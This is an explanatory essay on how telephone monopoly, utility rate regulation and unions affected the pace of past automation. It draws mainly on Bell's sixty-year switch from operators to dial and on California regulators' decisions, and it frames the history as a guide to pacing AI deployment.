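# How market structure, regulation and unions paced past automation, and what this suggests for AI

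## What does it mean to pace a technology, and who can do it?

Pacing a technology means deliberately changing how fast people put it to use, without banning it outright. It concerns deployment, not the research that produces the technology. Governments and unions have paced automation on purpose. They have also sped it up or slowed it down by accident, while trying to hold down prices, protect jobs or prevent crashes.

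The best-known American cases come from three industries. The Bell System, the telephone network that AT&T owned, spent nearly sixty years replacing its operators with dial equipment. Railroads kept firemen, who had fed the boilers of steam engines, on diesel locomotives for decades. Banks installed cash machines under laws that limited where they could open branches. In all three industries the machine worked long before it was in general use, and it is not obvious how much of the delay came from institutions rather than from cost and technical difficulty. The answer matters for AI because a government or union that wanted to pace it would probably use similar tools.

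### Four dates

The adoption lag is the time between a technology becoming usable and coming into general use. Its length depends heavily on the dates chosen, so it helps to distinguish the invention, the first commercial use, the point when half the market has switched, and the closing of the last manual site. *Innovation and Diffusion* (Hall, 2004) reserves "innovation" for the first public use of a new product or practice and calls its later spread "diffusion".

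Automatic telephone switching shows how long a technology can take to spread after its invention. Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented it in 1889, and the first commercial exchange to use it opened in La Porte, Indiana, on November 3, 1892, according to *Goodbye, Operator* (Price 2019). *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross 2021) reports that dial service reached 32 percent of the Bell System by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. Bell closed its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island off California, in 1978. An independent company in Bryant Pond, Maine, ran a manual switchboard from its owners' living room until 1983, when it had 481 customers, according to the Maine State Museum's *Bryant Pond Switchboard*.

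The lag was three, about forty-five or ninety-four years, depending on how it is measured. The longest figure is probably the least useful. About 2,000 people lived on Catalina in 1978, and a rule that delayed their dial phones would have mattered far less to operators and subscribers than one that moved the midpoint of the whole changeover by five years.

Economists often measure how long a technology takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual users, which avoids having to date the very start and end of its spread. Manuelli and Seshadri's *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* collects estimates that average 15 years for one group of 21 innovations and range from 15 to 30 years for most of another group of 265, with about 25 years for diesel locomotives and only 4 to 12 for hybrid corn. Lags are longer when counted from invention. Comin and Hobijn's *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*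 (2010) estimated that countries adopted 15 technologies an average of 45 years after invention, with newer technologies arriving faster. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a later paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, found an average of 41 years for 31 technologies. A lag of several decades is therefore ordinary, and no single kind of regulation or union can account for all of it.

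### The S-shaped curve

The share of potential users who have adopted a technology usually follows an S-curve over time, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. *Adoption of New Technology* (Hall and Khan, 2003) gives two standard explanations. In the first, potential users differ in how much the technology is worth to them, and most value it at close to the average. As the price falls, a few enthusiasts adopt it, then the large middle group, then the stragglers. In the second, users are alike but hear about the technology from one another, so adoption speeds up as word spreads and slows once few people remain to be told. Both produce a slow start and a long tail without any institution holding adoption back.

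### The adoption test

Underneath the curve lies a simple piece of arithmetic. A firm automates a task when

*saving per unit × units per year > yearly cost of the machine.*

Suppose a telephone exchange can buy a switching machine for $100,000. The machine lasts twenty years, so it loses $5,000 of its value each year. The owners also want 5 percent a year on the money tied up in it, which adds another $5,000 and brings the yearly cost to $10,000. If the machine saves one cent of operators' wages on every call, it breaks even at a million calls a year. An exchange that handles two million calls would save $20,000 in wages and should buy the machine. One that handles 400,000 calls would save $4,000 and should keep its operators, however well the machine works.

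The yearly cost has to include everything else the firm must change to make the machine useful, which can cost more than the machine itself. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that shops taking up barcode scanners in the 1970s also needed inventory software, trained staff and suppliers who printed the codes on their packaging. Hall and Khan stress that a firm is really choosing between adopting now and adopting later. It cannot get most of its installation costs back, so if it is unsure of the benefit, it has good reason to wait until the saving is comfortably above the cost.

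### Where institutions enter

A craft union organizes the workers of one trade and bargains on their behalf. It affects the test by changing how much the machine saves on labor. Its main tool is the work rule, a contract clause that fixes who must do a task or how many people must be present. If the contract obliges the exchange to keep half of the operators whom the machine would replace, the saving drops to half a cent a call and the break-even point doubles to two million calls. But if the union wins a raise that lifts the saving to two cents, the break-even point falls to 500,000 calls and smaller exchanges start to automate. A union may also accept the machine and bargain over attrition, meaning that the firm cuts jobs only as people leave, which delays the saving but doesn't prevent it.

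The utility commission enters through capital cost. A regulated monopoly is a firm that has a territory more or less to itself and in return lets the state control its prices; the Wisconsin PSC's *How Rates Are Changed* describes the state's electric and gas companies in roughly these terms. The commission is the state body that approves the firm's prices, service and investments. The traditional method, rate-of-return regulation, works by a formula:

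*allowed revenue = expenses + (allowed rate of return × rate base).*

Expenses here cover wages, supplies, taxes and depreciation (the equipment's yearly loss of value). *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*, from NARUC, the state commissioners' association, lists taxes and depreciation as separate terms, but the result is the same. The rate base is the capital on which the firm may earn its return. NARUC describes that return as "authorized (not guaranteed)", meaning the commission sets prices that should yield it, but the firm may still fall short.

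Before the machine is installed, the two-million-call exchange has expenses of $60,000 and a rate base of $200,000, so under the formula, at a 5 percent return, the commission allows it $70,000 in revenue. The machine removes $20,000 of wages and adds $5,000 of depreciation, which brings expenses down to $45,000, while the rate base rises to $300,000. Allowed revenue falls to $60,000, so customers pay $10,000 less. The owners' return rises from $10,000 to $15,000, just enough to pay them for the extra capital.

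At the 400,000-call exchange, the same machine fails the adoption test by $6,000 a year. If the exchange buys it anyway and the commission admits it to the rate base, allowed revenue rises by exactly $6,000, so customers cover the loss and the owners still earn 5 percent on a larger sum. A regulated firm therefore has little reason to avoid a purchase that an unregulated firm would have no reason to make. This is one form of the complaint in Jamison's *Rate of Return Regulation* that the method gives companies only weak incentives to operate efficiently.

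Whether a utility's owners profit from automating then depends on whether the commission admits the new plant to the rate base. The Kansas Corporation Commission's *How Rates Are Set* explains that new plant must be in service and "used and required to be used" before it counts, and that plant outside the rate base has no effect on rates. If the commission refuses to admit a machine, the owners bear its whole cost, and at the next review the commission passes the wage savings to customers through lower prices. In principle, a commission could therefore pace automation machine by machine and year by year.

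Regulators with the power to slow a technology may choose not to use it. When a larger company bought the hand-cranked Bryant Pond phone system and proposed converting it to dial, 72 percent of the subscribers polled wanted to keep the crank and 10 percent wanted dial, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Last US hand-crank phone system may be disconnected*. The Maine commissioners agreed that the quality of service would drop, but they approved the conversion by two votes to one. The Maine Historical Society's *Hand-cranked phones to be replaced, Bryant Pond, 1982* (1982) dates the decision to June 25, 1982.

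Legislatures and safety regulators control whether a machine may run and under what conditions, such as inspections, certificates or a minimum crew. Their rules can change how much a firm would save by using the machine, but without a permit the firm can't use it at all, however large the saving. Rules can also push firms to adopt a technology. Hall and Khan cite research on American paper mills between 1972 and 1990, in which new mills under stricter environmental rules were more likely to choose cleaner processes, while spending on pollution control crowded out spending on production machinery. They also cite a study of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once regulated American airlines. Because price competition was limited, airlines competed on quality and bought new types of aircraft quickly.

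Courts can uphold or overturn the decisions of the other actors, but only when someone brings a case. In Kansas, for instance, a party that loses before the commission can ask it to reconsider and then appeal to a court. The threat of a lawsuit can also shape a whole market. AT&T settled with the US Department of Justice in 1913, after buying up competitors and refusing to connect with others, and Feigenbaum and Gross treat that settlement as the point at which the company effectively became a regulated monopoly.

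A standards body, usually a committee of engineers from competing firms, publishes a common specification so that equipment from different makers works together. This can increase the number of users who share the cost of a machine. Three towns with 400,000 calls each fail the test alone, but if compatible lines let one machine serve all three, their combined 1.2 million calls pass it. Users can also share machines without any committee. Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, found a surprisingly large number of small farmers among the early buyers of mechanical reapers, and they credit local markets and cooperative arrangements for reaping services. Most standards bodies cannot compel anyone, so when they slow a technology, it is usually by failing to agree.

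### Why cause is hard to establish

A slow rollout in a regulated industry does not by itself show that regulation slowed it. In the example, the exchange with 400,000 calls stays manual even in a country with no commission and no union, and a country full of small exchanges will take a long time to finish automating whatever its laws.

Tractors spread slowly through American farming between 1910 and 1960, although farming had no monopoly and no utility commission, and many economists looked for a hidden obstacle. Manuelli and Seshadri built a model with no obstacles, in which farmers rent land, horses and machines at market prices and maximize profit. The model reproduced the S-shaped path of adoption when they gave it actual prices, interest rates and wages, along with estimates of how much tractors had improved. Farm wages stagnated until about 1930, halved by 1934 and doubled only in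 the 1940s, so for a long time a team of horses and the labor to drive it remained a sensible choice. Slow adoption therefore doesn't by itself show that something held a technology back. But the model takes wages and tractor quality as given, so it can't rule out that an institution held back either one.

Comparisons offer a way around this problem, though each kind has its own weakness. One kind is between countries. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976; Australia's dates are 1912 and 1991. A state-owned postal organization ran the telephones in both countries, so Feigenbaum and Gross infer that long delays were not peculiar to the American system. That seems right about American rate regulation, but the comparison is much weaker evidence against monopoly as a cause of delay, because a single provider dominated in all three countries.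 They concede that the effect of monopoly is hard to determine without a competitive market for comparison.

American states offer a closer match because they buy the same equipment in the same national market under different laws. But states do not choose their laws at random. Besley and Case (2000), in *Unnatural Experiments*, warn that if state policy responds to local economic and political conditions, researchers must identify and control for those conditions before attributing any effect to the policy. For example, a state with a strong rail union might pass a law requiring large train crews, but it might have had large crews without the law. Laurence Baker tried to address this problem in a 2001 study described by Hall and Khan. After controlling for fixed differences between states and for whether each hospital had taken up earlier technologies, the study found that hospitals were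 less likely to buy MRI scanners where cost-cutting health insurers held more of the market.

The most convincing comparisons look at the same firms before and after a rule changes, and check whether the firms most exposed to the rule changed most. *Input and Technology Choices in Regulated Industries* (Acemoglu and Finkelstein, 2008) does this for American hospitals in the 1980s, when Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, went from reimbursing hospitals' costs in full to reimbursing only part of them. The new rules made labor more expensive for hospitals relative to equipment, and hospitals with many Medicare patients were more exposed to them than hospitals with few. After the change, the more exposed hospitals cut labor, raised their capital per worker substantially and appear to have adopted a range of new medical technologies sooner.

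## Why did Bell take nearly sixty years to replace its telephone operators?

Bell's first dial telephones came into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919, and its last manual exchange closed in June 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross, who worked through AT&T's archives, attribute the delay to two problems. Until about 1917, Bell could not use automatic switches profitably because nearly everything else it did relied on having an operator on the line. After that, the switches saved a lot of money in big cities but much less in the country's thousands of small towns.

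### From Strowger's switch to Santa Catalina

Strowger's switch let the caller do the operator's job. Each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses that moved a series of selectors at the exchange until they reached the line the caller wanted. Strowger received his patent in 1891, a year before the La Porte exchange opened. He offered the technology to Bell, which, according to Price, did not reply.

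Bell had some reason to be unimpressed by the early automatic switch. The basic design worked in small communities but needed many years of development before it suited a large city, according to the Bureau of Standards' *Telephone Service* (1921), a US government guide to the technology. The Bureau judged that the automatic switch became a real competitor only after about 1905, when engineers redesigned it to run on a common battery, a single battery at the exchange that powers every telephone. The manual system it competed with was also improving quickly. Manual switchboards had begun moving to the common battery in 1896. Lamps now showed an operator when a caller needed her, and she could handle many more calls.

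Bell's pilot tests of automatic equipment in the early 1900s failed, and an internal AT&T history from 1937 concluded that the machines "did not permit any material savings or better service than manual." In 1904 Bell's staff studied the Strowger exchanges that independent companies were running in Chicago, Dayton and three other cities. AT&T tested automatic equipment almost continuously from 1907, but the machines took about another ten years to match operators on speed and errors. In 1917 AT&T began advising its regional companies to adopt dial for local calls in large cities with several exchanges. Its engineers expected to need 70 to 80 percent fewer operators.

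The advice came two years before the 1919 operators' strike, so the strike can't have prompted it. Price gives most weight to the steep rise in wages during and after the First World War. AT&T's records mention rising wages and a shortage of qualified operators. As late as 1930, an internal memo warned that if growth continued, the company would soon need most of the young women in American cities as operators. But local hiring conditions don't seem to explain which cities automated first. Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities where more young women already had jobs, a rough sign that operators were hard to find, did not automate earlier than others.

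Sources disagree about Bell's first automatic office, mostly because they count different things. AT&T's *100 years ago* gives Norfolk, on November 8, 1919. Price says Bell installed its first fully automated office on December 10, 1921. According to Telephone World's *Telephone Switch Timeline*, Norfolk was the first automatic exchange installed for Bell, rather than inherited from a company it had bought. But Automatic Electric, the successor to Strowger's firm, installed it. Western Electric, Bell's manufacturing arm, made its first Strowger-type switch for Dallas in July 1921.

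The December 1921 date probably refers to Bell's first panel exchange, which used a different kind of automatic switch intended for large cities. Telephone World puts that exchange in Omaha in 1920. The later date seems more likely, because in June 1921 the Bureau of Standards still called the panel system "practically a new system" and expected its large-scale introduction soon. New York got dial service in 1922. The changeover should be measured from the start of dialing in Norfolk, when Bell customers first dialed on equipment the company had chosen to install.

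The share of Bell telephones on dial rose from there to 32 percent in 1930 and 60 percent in 1940. It reached 75 percent, or 26.5 million telephones, in 1950, according to the blog post *1950 telephone industry* (The Inventions of Men, 2012). Converting the remaining quarter took another 28 years.

Bell planned few new conversions to dial after the Depression hit, and limits on copper during the Second World War stopped new installations almost completely. Feigenbaum and Gross think these interruptions were too short to explain much of the delay, and the figures support this view. The dial share still rose by 28 percentage points during the 1930s. Even if the two interruptions together delayed Bell by a full decade, they would leave nearly fifty years unexplained.

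### Why one task held up the rest

In the 1920s operators made up more than half of Bell's workforce, and connecting calls was only part of their job. In a city, an "A" operator answered the caller and usually passed the call to a "B" operator, who rang the other end. The A operator also timed the call and wrote the ticket for the bill. Other operators looked up numbers or dealt with wrong numbers. Price describes an older style of service in which an operator knew her 50 to 100 customers by name, took messages for them, woke them in the morning and called the doctor in an emergency.

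Feigenbaum and Gross call switching an *integral task*, one that interacts with nearly every other activity of the firm. To have machines do the switching, Bell had to find another way to do everything else that relied on operators. It needed telephones with dials, new directories, and new ways to handle emergencies, provide information and monitor calls. Its accountants had to adjust to spending that had shifted from wages to equipment, and any change in prices needed a regulator's approval.

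The numbering system was a less obvious problem. Callers in a big city asked for an exchange by name and then gave four digits, but they couldn't dial a name on a dial that had only numbers. Bell assigned letters to the numbers so that callers could dial a three-character code for the exchange. Feigenbaum and Gross think dial service might not have been possible without these letters.

Both systems also had to run at once while a city changed over. People with dial telephones still needed to reach people on manual exchanges, and the Bureau of Standards describes equipment in both kinds of office just for these calls.

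Converting a single exchange from operators to dial took years of preparation, although the switch itself, known as the cutover, took only minutes. The regional company that ran the exchange decided when to convert it. It then had to extend or replace the building, install the machinery, hand out telephones and directories, and teach everyone to dial. In 1936 AT&T made a short film that cinemas showed in the week before a cutover. The cutover usually happened at midnight on a Saturday, when technicians cut the wires to the old switchboard and connected the new equipment.

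Feigenbaum and Gross looked for signs of this reorganization in census records of telephone workers. They compared cities of up to 100,000 people before and after their first cutover, using cities without one as a baseline. They describe the fall in the number of operators as nearly 50 percent, but their estimate, a drop of 0.44 in the logarithm, converts to about 36 percent. Telephone companies also employed fewer electricians and more electrical engineers, clerks and mechanics. The number of managers rose slightly, and the number of workers per manager fell by about 13, against an average of 22.

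British figures are similar. In 1949 a minister told Parliament that converting six large exchanges had cut the operating staff they needed by about half, according to Hansard (1949), the official record of its debates. Both reductions are well short of the 70 to 80 percent that AT&T's engineers had expected, though the American figure includes long-distance and information operators, whom dial service did not yet replace.

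The census evidence shows that reorganization accompanied automation, but not that the need to reorganize delayed automation before 1917. For the second claim, Feigenbaum and Gross rely mainly on AT&T's own documents, and AT&T had good reason to make its delay sound sensible. Some independent telephone companies automated years before Bell, even though they also had to send bills and handle emergencies. But they mostly automated small exchanges, where there was less to reorganize.

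### When automating one task makes things worse

Feigenbaum and Gross use a model to show how a firm could reasonably turn down a machine that works. The firm has *n* activities, such as billing or directory help. Each activity involves a task of its own plus the integral task, which here is switching. The firm can do any task by hand or by machine. Using a machine for either of an activity's two tasks lowers its cost by α/2. The activity also costs β less if both tasks use the same method, whether that is manual or automatic. So β is the value of having the two fit together:

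*cost of one activity = 1 − (α/2 for each of its two tasks done by machine) − (β if both use the same method)*

In the model, the cost of a unit of output is the sum of the activity costs multiplied by *n*, on the assumption that a firm with more activities is more complicated to run.

Suppose a firm has three activities, with α = 0.2 and β = 0.15. If all three are manual, each costs 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. If the firm automates only switching, each activity saves 0.10 from the machine but loses the 0.15 saving from a good fit, so its cost rises to 0.90.

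| What the firm automates | Cost of one activity | Cost per unit | Tasks to automate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 7.65 | 0 |
| Switching only | 0.90 | 8.10 | 1 |
| Switching and the other three tasks | 0.65 | 5.85 | 4 |

The firm in this example should refuse the switching machine even if it is free, which is true whenever β is greater than α/2. Automating everything would cut the unit cost by 1.80, but the firm would have to pay to automate four tasks instead of one.

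Better machines can let the firm start by automating switching alone. If engineers double α from 0.2 to 0.4, that step brings the unit cost down to 7.20.

A bigger market also makes automation more profitable. Suppose customers buy *M* − *P* units at a price of *P*, and the firm sets the price that earns it the most. Its profit before paying for any machines is then (*M* − unit cost)² / 4. Automating everything adds about 2.9 to profit when *M* = 10 and about 11.9 when *M* = 20, so doubling the size of the market here makes the same equipment worth about four times as much.

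Feigenbaum and Gross assume β rather than measure it, so we can't use their model to find out how large it was for Bell. A low α, meaning machines that weren't very good yet, would also have kept Bell from automating, and the failed pilot tests support that explanation. But no improvement to the switch itself could have fixed the numbering problem, so α and β probably both mattered.

### Why small towns waited

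An exchange with *Q* subscribers must be able to make *Q*(*Q* − 1)/2 different connections. That is about 101,000 for 450 subscribers and just over a billion for 45,000. A hundred times as many subscribers means about ten thousand times as many possible connections.

Feigenbaum and Gross assume that the cost of manual switching grows with the number of possible connections, so a machine saves more per call in a large city. This gives large cities a stronger advantage than in the simple adoption test described earlier, where the machine saved one cent on every call and large cities benefited only from having more calls.

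The formula counts possible calls rather than actual ones because in a big city the two ends of a call were often on different exchanges, so it took two or three operators, who had to know more exchange names and reach more positions on the board. But the formula probably overstates the problem. Between 1902 and 1917, when most callers still went through an operator, the number of calls in the United States more than quadrupled, yet the industry's employees per million calls fell from 15.5 to 12.0. Better switchboards seem to have more than made up for the growing complexity, at least nationally.

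The evidence that size mattered doesn't depend on the formula. AT&T kept no full list of cutovers, so Feigenbaum and Gross built one. Their assistants searched three online newspaper archives for reports published between 1917 and 1940, checked more than 26,000 pages, and found 676 cities with a cutover by April 1940. Adding an AT&T list of first cutovers in cities of more than 50,000 people, most of which were already on the newspaper list, brought the total to 688.

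They then matched the cutovers to census records for about 3,000 cities and towns. Of the 50 largest cities in 1910, 98 percent had at least some dial service by 1940. The figure was 79 percent for cities ranked 51 to 100, 31 percent for those ranked 101 to 500, and 7 percent for the rest. The order in which cities converted follows the same pattern:

| First cutover | Number of cities | Average adult population in 1910 |
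|---|---|---|
| 1921–1925 | 62 | 116,820 |
| 1926–1930 | 114 | 43,870 |
| 1931–1935 | 67 | 18,410 |
| 1936–1940 | 60 | 9,140 |
| None by April 1940 | 2,660 | 4,060 |

City size remains a strong predictor when cities are compared only with others in the same state. Those cities had the same utility commission, so differences between commissions can't have produced the pattern.

Some of the gap comes from how cities are counted. A big city counts as automated once a single exchange has converted, and New York had hundreds, while a small town usually converted all at once. Small towns are also more likely to be missing from the newspaper archives, but this problem looks minor because the cities on the list held about 53 percent of the population in 1940, close to the 56 percent dial share that AT&T recorded at the end of 1939.

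A bigger weakness is that the data stop in 1940, 38 years before Bell finished converting. Feigenbaum and Gross extend their explanation to the later years by noting that 43.5 percent of Americans lived in rural areas in 1940, and more than a quarter still did in 1980. That is reasonable, but very small exchanges don't fit the theory well. A village with only a few calls a night still needed someone awake at the switchboard, and a machine would have saved that whole wage. According to Price, Bell sometimes put automatic equipment in small places until they grew large enough to justify an operator. Size can therefore explain why New York converted decades before a country town, but it is less clear why the last towns waited until the 1970s.

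### Were Britain and Australia any faster?

In Britain and Australia, where the state ran the telephones, the changeover took even longer than Bell's.

Britain's first automatic exchange opened at Epsom, Surrey, in May 1912, four months after the Post Office finished buying out its private rival. According to the Science Museum curator John Liffen, the Post Office then tried several systems and chose a version of Strowger's in 1922. When the Epsom exchange needed enlarging in the early 1930s, the Post Office replaced it with a manual one. Richard Allwood writes in *The final call for the traditional telephone exchange* that the last manual exchange, at Portree on the Isle of Skye, closed in October 1976.

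In January 1931, 298,000 of Britain's 1.25 million subscribers, or 24 percent, were on automatic exchanges, according to Hansard (1931), compared with 32 percent for Bell in 1930. Only 11 percent of British exchanges were automatic, because the Post Office had converted the bigger ones first. An automatic exchange had about 570 subscribers on average and a manual one about 220.

London was well ahead of the rest of Britain. It had 74 percent of its lines on automatic exchanges before the war and 84.5 percent by 1953, according to Hansard (1953). In 1939 the government expected to finish converting London by about 1944, and one member of Parliament complained in Hansard (1939) that other countries were moving much faster. By 1966 the national figure was 94 percent. The Postmaster-General promised in Hansard (1966) that the remaining 340 manual exchanges would be gone by 1970, but the last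 ones stayed in use until 1976.

Australia's first automatic exchange opened in Geelong on July 6, 1912, according to the Victorian Heritage Database's *Former Telephone Exchange*. Its last manual exchange, at Wanaaring in New South Wales, closed in December 1991, according to *Telecomms in Australia*. Here too, cities were automated first. More than 75 percent of Melbourne's lines were automatic by 1939, while 63 percent of the country's rural telephones were still manual in 1960.

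In Melbourne, the newness of the existing exchanges also delayed automation, a cause unrelated to size or regulation. The Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering's *Technology in Australia 1788-1988* reports that in 1914, 85 percent of the city's subscribers were on exchanges less than four years old, which left little to automate at first. A telephone company with a worn-out switchboard has to buy a replacement anyway, so the savings from an automatic switch only need to cover its extra cost, rather than the whole cost as they would if the switchboard were nearly new. Sydney accordingly converted its manual exchanges as they filled up or wore out.

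These comparisons show that a long changeover could happen without American regulation, but they don't rule out monopoly as a cause. They also support the argument about size, since the cities went first under state ownership too. However, the systems could have finished at similar dates for different reasons. Sydney dropped a stage of its plan because of wartime money problems, and other constraints that Bell did not face may also have slowed state systems.

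The pace also varied among state-owned systems. New Zealand's government ran its telephones too, and 42 percent of them were on dial by March 1929, a higher share than Bell had reached a year later. The closing dates are especially weak evidence because Portree, Wanaaring and Santa Catalina were all tiny, remote places. The comparison is too rough to show whether American regulation sped up or delayed the midpoint of Bell's changeover by five years.

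## Did rate regulation slow or speed telephone automation?

Economic theory gives opposite answers to this question. Both start from the rate-of-return formula that state commissions used to set telephone prices.

One answer is that the formula weakened the motive to save labor. If a company cuts $20,000 from its wage bill and the commission then lowers its prices enough to reduce its revenue by $20,000, the owners gain nothing from reorganizing the exchange. An unregulated company would keep the money, at least until competitors forced its prices down.

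Rate regulation may instead have sped automation by giving companies a reason to buy machines, even poor ones. Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, modeled a monopoly that maximizes its profit while a regulator limits its return on capital. As Corey (1971) restates their conditions, the allowed return must be higher than the firm's cost of capital but lower than what the firm would earn without regulation. The owners then profit from every extra dollar in the rate base, so the firm uses more capital and less labor than the cheapest method would require, which economists call the Averch-Johnson effect. Averch and Johnson applied their model to the American telephone and telegraph industry and concluded that it helped explain companies' behavior there.

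### When a bad machine pays

The $100,000 machine in the adoption test costs $10,000 a year, including the 5 percent return investors want, and saves $4,000 a year in wages at the small telephone exchange and $20,000 at the large one. The table shows the yearly results if the owners buy it, assuming that an unregulated exchange keeps its prices the same and that a commission adjusts a regulated exchange's prices immediately.

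| | Small exchange: owners' gain | Small exchange: customers' bills | Large exchange: owners' gain | Large exchange: customers' bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregulated | −$6,000 | no change | +$10,000 | no change |
| Allowed return of 4% | −$1,000 | +$5,000 | −$1,000 | −$11,000 |
| Allowed return of 5% | $0 | +$6,000 | $0 | −$10,000 |
| Allowed return of 7% | +$2,000 | +$8,000 | +$2,000 | −$8,000 |

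If regulators allow a return of 7 percent, the machine that loses money for an unregulated owner earns a regulated one $2,000 a year, at customers' expense. The owners' gain is the same in both exchanges because it depends only on the gap between the allowed return and the cost of capital. A generous commission would therefore encourage owners to install a wasteful machine, while one that allowed only 4 percent would discourage them from installing a machine that saves customers $11,000 a year.

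State commissions limited what companies could add to the rate base. *Telecommunications Modernization* (Wheatley, Selwyn and Kravtin, 1988) reports that they had long required companies to justify new equipment by showing that it would make their operations more efficient. The Bell companies typically did so with a study comparing the cost of keeping the old equipment with the cost of replacing it. The Averch-Johnson effect also favors capital of every kind, including new buildings, so it favors dial only because a dial exchange needs more capital than a manual one.

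Feigenbaum and Gross think that regulation, on balance, encouraged the adoption of dial. AT&T could use its spending on switches to justify higher prices. And if regulators fixed its profit margin, it could only increase its profits by handling more calls, which meant clearing the bottleneck at the switchboard. These arguments are reasonable, but Feigenbaum and Gross didn't test them by comparing strict regulators with lenient ones.

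### The gap between reviews

A commission changes prices at a rate case, a formal review of the company's costs, and these reviews can be years apart. Pacific Telephone, Bell's regional company in California, first submitted one request in January 1978 and got its decision in July 1979. Economists call the delay between a change in costs and the matching change in prices *regulatory lag*.

The delay between rate reviews restores some of the motive to save labor. Suppose the large exchange buys the machine just after a review that allowed it a 5 percent return, and the next review is three years away. Its prices stay the same while its yearly costs, including the cost of capital, fall by $10,000. The owners keep $30,000 before the commission passes the saving on to customers.

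Regulatory lag also makes the wasteful machine less attractive. At the small exchange, with an allowed return of 7 percent, the owners lose $6,000 a year until the next review adds the machine to the rate base. If that review comes after three years, they are $18,000 behind and need another nine years of $2,000 gains to break even.

But the company has some control over the timing. It can ask for a price rise that takes effect the day the new equipment starts work, and it has no reason to hurry a review when its costs are falling. Pacific asked for such a rise in Los Banos, California, in 1940.

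### Los Banos pays 25 cents more for dial

In April 1940, the city of Los Banos, its chamber of commerce and three other local organizations asked the California Railroad Commission, which regulated the state's telephones, for help getting dial service. Pacific was willing to replace the town's old magneto system if it could charge 25 cents a month more for most kinds of service. A family with its own line would pay $2.75 instead of $2.50. The company canvassed all 391 subscribers whose bills would rise, and 375 of them signed cards accepting the increase.

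Pacific gave the commission its accounts for 1939 and a forecast for 1941:

| | 1939, manual | 1941, dial (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Telephones at year end | 502 | 571 |
| Revenue | $18,633 | $21,870 |
| Expenses | $18,876 | $18,850 |
| Profit or loss | −$243 | $3,020 |
| Average plant and working assets | $58,030 | $80,370 |
| Return on plant and working assets | −0.4% | 3.8% |

The surviving copy of the decision appears to give the 1939 revenue as $18,533, but that would make the loss $343 instead of the stated $243. The decision also gives the loss as 4.2 percent of plant, which must be an error for 0.42 percent. The corrected percentage matches a loss of $243, so the revenue was almost certainly $18,633.

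The price rise accounts for only part of the improvement. Twenty-five cents a month from 391 subscribers comes to $1,173 a year, a little over a third of the $3,237 in extra revenue. The rest had to come from growth, since Pacific expected to add 69 telephones. Without the price rise, the forecast return would have been about 2.3 percent.

Expenses fell by only $26. The saving from dial depends on what operators would have cost by 1941. If manual expenses had grown in line with the number of telephones, they would have reached about $21,500, and dial would have saved roughly $2,600 a year on $22,340 of extra plant. If the existing operators could have handled 69 more telephones, dial would have saved almost nothing. The decision doesn't indicate which was more likely.

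The Averch-Johnson effect does not fit Los Banos well, because a return of 3.8 percent would attract Pacific only if it could raise money for less than that. But the commission clearly helped bring dial service to the town. Pacific would convert the exchange only if it could raise prices. The commission approved the increase, noting that the new prices were similar to those elsewhere in California, and ordered Pacific to install the system by March 1, 1941.

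The decision mentions operators only to explain that some would remain in the town and that operators in Fresno would answer information requests when the local operator was off duty. It doesn't discuss the jobs that dial would replace, even though telephone automation came up as a cause of unemployment at congressional hearings that year. Maine's commission, which approved the end of the Bryant Pond switchboard in 1982, also weighed the effect on subscribers. It counted displaced operators only as a saved expense.

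### The senators who would not dial

Some customers opposed dial telephones. On May 22, 1930, the United States Senate passed a resolution, without objection, to replace every dial telephone in its part of the Capitol and in its office building with a manual one within 30 days. The stated complaint was that senators now had to "perform the duties of telephone operators." The sponsor, Carter Glass of Virginia, hoped the telephone company would respond by removing dial phones from the rest of Washington too. That company, Chesapeake and Potomac, had installed Bell's first dial telephones in Norfolk in 1919.

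Clarence Dill of Washington State complained that dialing took two hands and good light, and that not turning the dial quite far enough gave a wrong number. But some younger senators preferred dial phones. The day before the phones were due to be removed, Millard Tydings of Maryland proposed letting each senator choose, but opponents of dial blocked him. In the end the company agreed to supply telephones that worked both by dial and through an operator.

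Glass and Dill had a point, because some of the labor that dial saved was work that callers now did without pay, and a company's accounts don't record it. A commission that counted the caller's time would find a smaller saving from dial than the company did. But the Senate was acting as a customer here, and an unusually powerful one. A household that disliked dialing could complain to its commission, but the company didn't have to build it a special telephone.

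### California orders Pacific to automate

By the late 1970s, California's commission, now the Public Utilities Commission, was pushing Pacific to automate faster than the company wanted. The dispute was about *teleprocessing*, which let staff who dealt with customers look up records and enter orders on computer screens instead of paper.

Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission learned that AT&T was planning a teleprocessing system for all its regional companies but didn't expect to finish until 1986. Pacific Telephone told the staff that it had made no special study of the costs and savings, and that a study would be slow and expensive (*Decision No. 90642*, 1979). The staff then found five telephone companies already using teleprocessing. During the hearings, a Pacific witness described studies going back to 1975.

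The staff wanted the commission to set prices as if the system were already running, which would have cut the yearly expenses that customers had to cover by $57.7 million. The owners would have borne the cost of the company's failure to make those savings. The commission refused because the system would not exist in 1979, the *test year* whose costs it was using to set prices, but it ordered Pacific to have teleprocessing in place by the end of 1982.

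In the same decision, it ordered Pacific to make significant progress by the end of 1981 on automating calls from coin telephones, which Pacific had scheduled for between 1981 and 1983. Pacific's own plan showed that the coin system would save $14.3 million a year, and the staff calculated that it would return more than its cost in the first year. A similar system had been running in Phoenix since 1977.

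The coin system supports the argument that regulation weakened the motive to save labor. It needed little capital, so a company trying to enlarge its rate base would have had better places to spend its money. Most of the system's large savings would have gone to customers after the next rate review.

Pacific then asked for more time on teleprocessing. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Interim Opinion on Petition to Modify D.90642* (1981) sets out its plans:

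| | Residential service | Business service |
|---|---|---|
| Planned completion | June 1986 | late 1984 |
| Capital and start-up costs | $115 million | $44 million |
| Net saving per year | $40.6 million | $19.4 million |
| Reduction in staff | 1,766 | 434 |

The two systems together would have paid for themselves in less than three years. A staff witness testified that at least thirteen utilities had teleprocessing or were installing it, and that Pacific had frozen its own project for reasons that only its top managers knew. The staff recommended a deadline of the end of 1984. Pacific would earn more than its usual return on the new equipment if it met the deadline, and less if it didn't.

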